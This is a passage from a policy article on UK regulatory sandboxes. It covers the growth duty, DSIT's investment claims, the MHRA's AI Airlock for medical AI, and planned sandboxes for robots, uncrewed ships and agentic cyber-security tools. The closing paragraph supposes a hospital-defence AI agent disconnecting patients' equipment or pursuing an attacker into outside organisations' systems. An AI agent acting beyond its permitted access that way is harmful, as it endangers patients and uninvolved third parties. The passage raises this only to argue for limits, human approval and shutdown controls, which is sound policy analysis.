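The same bill may make that harder. It would strengthen the "growth duty", which requires regulators to consider economic growth, and let ministers issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for each regulator. The notes say that the duty must not undermine core objectives such as safety. Still, a regulator that helped to run a sandbox would be judging firms' products under a stronger growth duty. That adds to Allen's worry that regulators will want the firms in their sandboxes to succeed.

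DSIT's evidence for the economic benefits is also weaker than it looks. It expects participants to attract 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, but the study of British firms by Cornelli and colleagues found that firms' capital rose by about 15%. To support its claim that sandboxes which modify statutes deliver exceptional returns, DSIT cites a 40% faster route to market under the FCA's scheme. But the FCA can waive only its own rules, so the faster route is evidence for what a regulator can achieve without modifying statutes.

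### The medicines regulator's AI Airlock

The UK already has a medical AI sandbox that does not need the new powers. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, runs the AI Airlock to explore how existing law should apply to AI products. The Airlock is advisory, as DSIT says most British sandboxes are.

Its second phase includes TORTUS, which listens to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical notes. The doctor reviews the draft before it enters the patient's record. TORTUS is a class I medical device, the lowest risk class. A tool that only takes dictation faces different requirements from one that influences a diagnosis or treatment, and more complex tools need more evidence of safety.

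General-purpose models make that boundary hard to police. A company could build a note-taking tool on a large language model, and changing the tool's instructions could make it suggest a diagnosis. The Airlock is a good place to work out where the boundary lies, because patients keep all their legal protections while the regulator learns.

The Airlock is also looking at how often developers should be able to update their models, and how to avoid an excessive approval process without putting patients at risk. Upstart and the CFPB failed to solve this problem, so a workable answer would be useful well beyond medicine.

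The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) says the scheme has since received multi-year funding and has made the route to market clearer for AI medical devices. The report gives no figures to support the second claim, such as how many products have reached patients sooner.

Under an advisory scheme, the MHRA can explain what the law requires of a scan-reading product, but it cannot let that product work without a radiologist. The government similarly complains that the MHRA's other programmes for innovative treatments have to operate within current legislation. The Airlock could complement a statutory sandbox by settling as many questions as possible before ministers change any law.

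### Robots, ships and cyber agents

Some of the other planned sandboxes would be easier to contain than one for chatbots. The government wants to test ships with no crew on board and delivery robots on pavements, where laws as old as 1835 govern what may travel. A robot can hit only people near it, so limiting where it operates works almost as well as capping the number of customers. The progress report promises local leaders control over robot services in their area, which would also give a voice to people who never chose to take part. Councils could not control an online assistant in the same way, because it isn't tied to a location.

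Software agents are much harder to confine by place. In October 2026, HM Treasury announced in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the government would look into a sandbox for agentic cyber security tools, which are AI agents that defend computer systems. The government wants to support their use in critical infrastructure, public services and industry. HM Treasury did not say in the announcement whether the sandbox would relax any rules.

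An agent that protects a hospital's network needs extensive access to be useful, and a mistake could disconnect equipment that patients depend on. If it pursued an attacker into somebody else's computers, it could also harm an organisation that did not know about the test. A cap of ten hospitals would limit the harm to patients but do little to protect outside organisations. The licence would need to specify which systems the agent may enter, which actions need a person's approval, and how staff can shut it down without losing their other defences.
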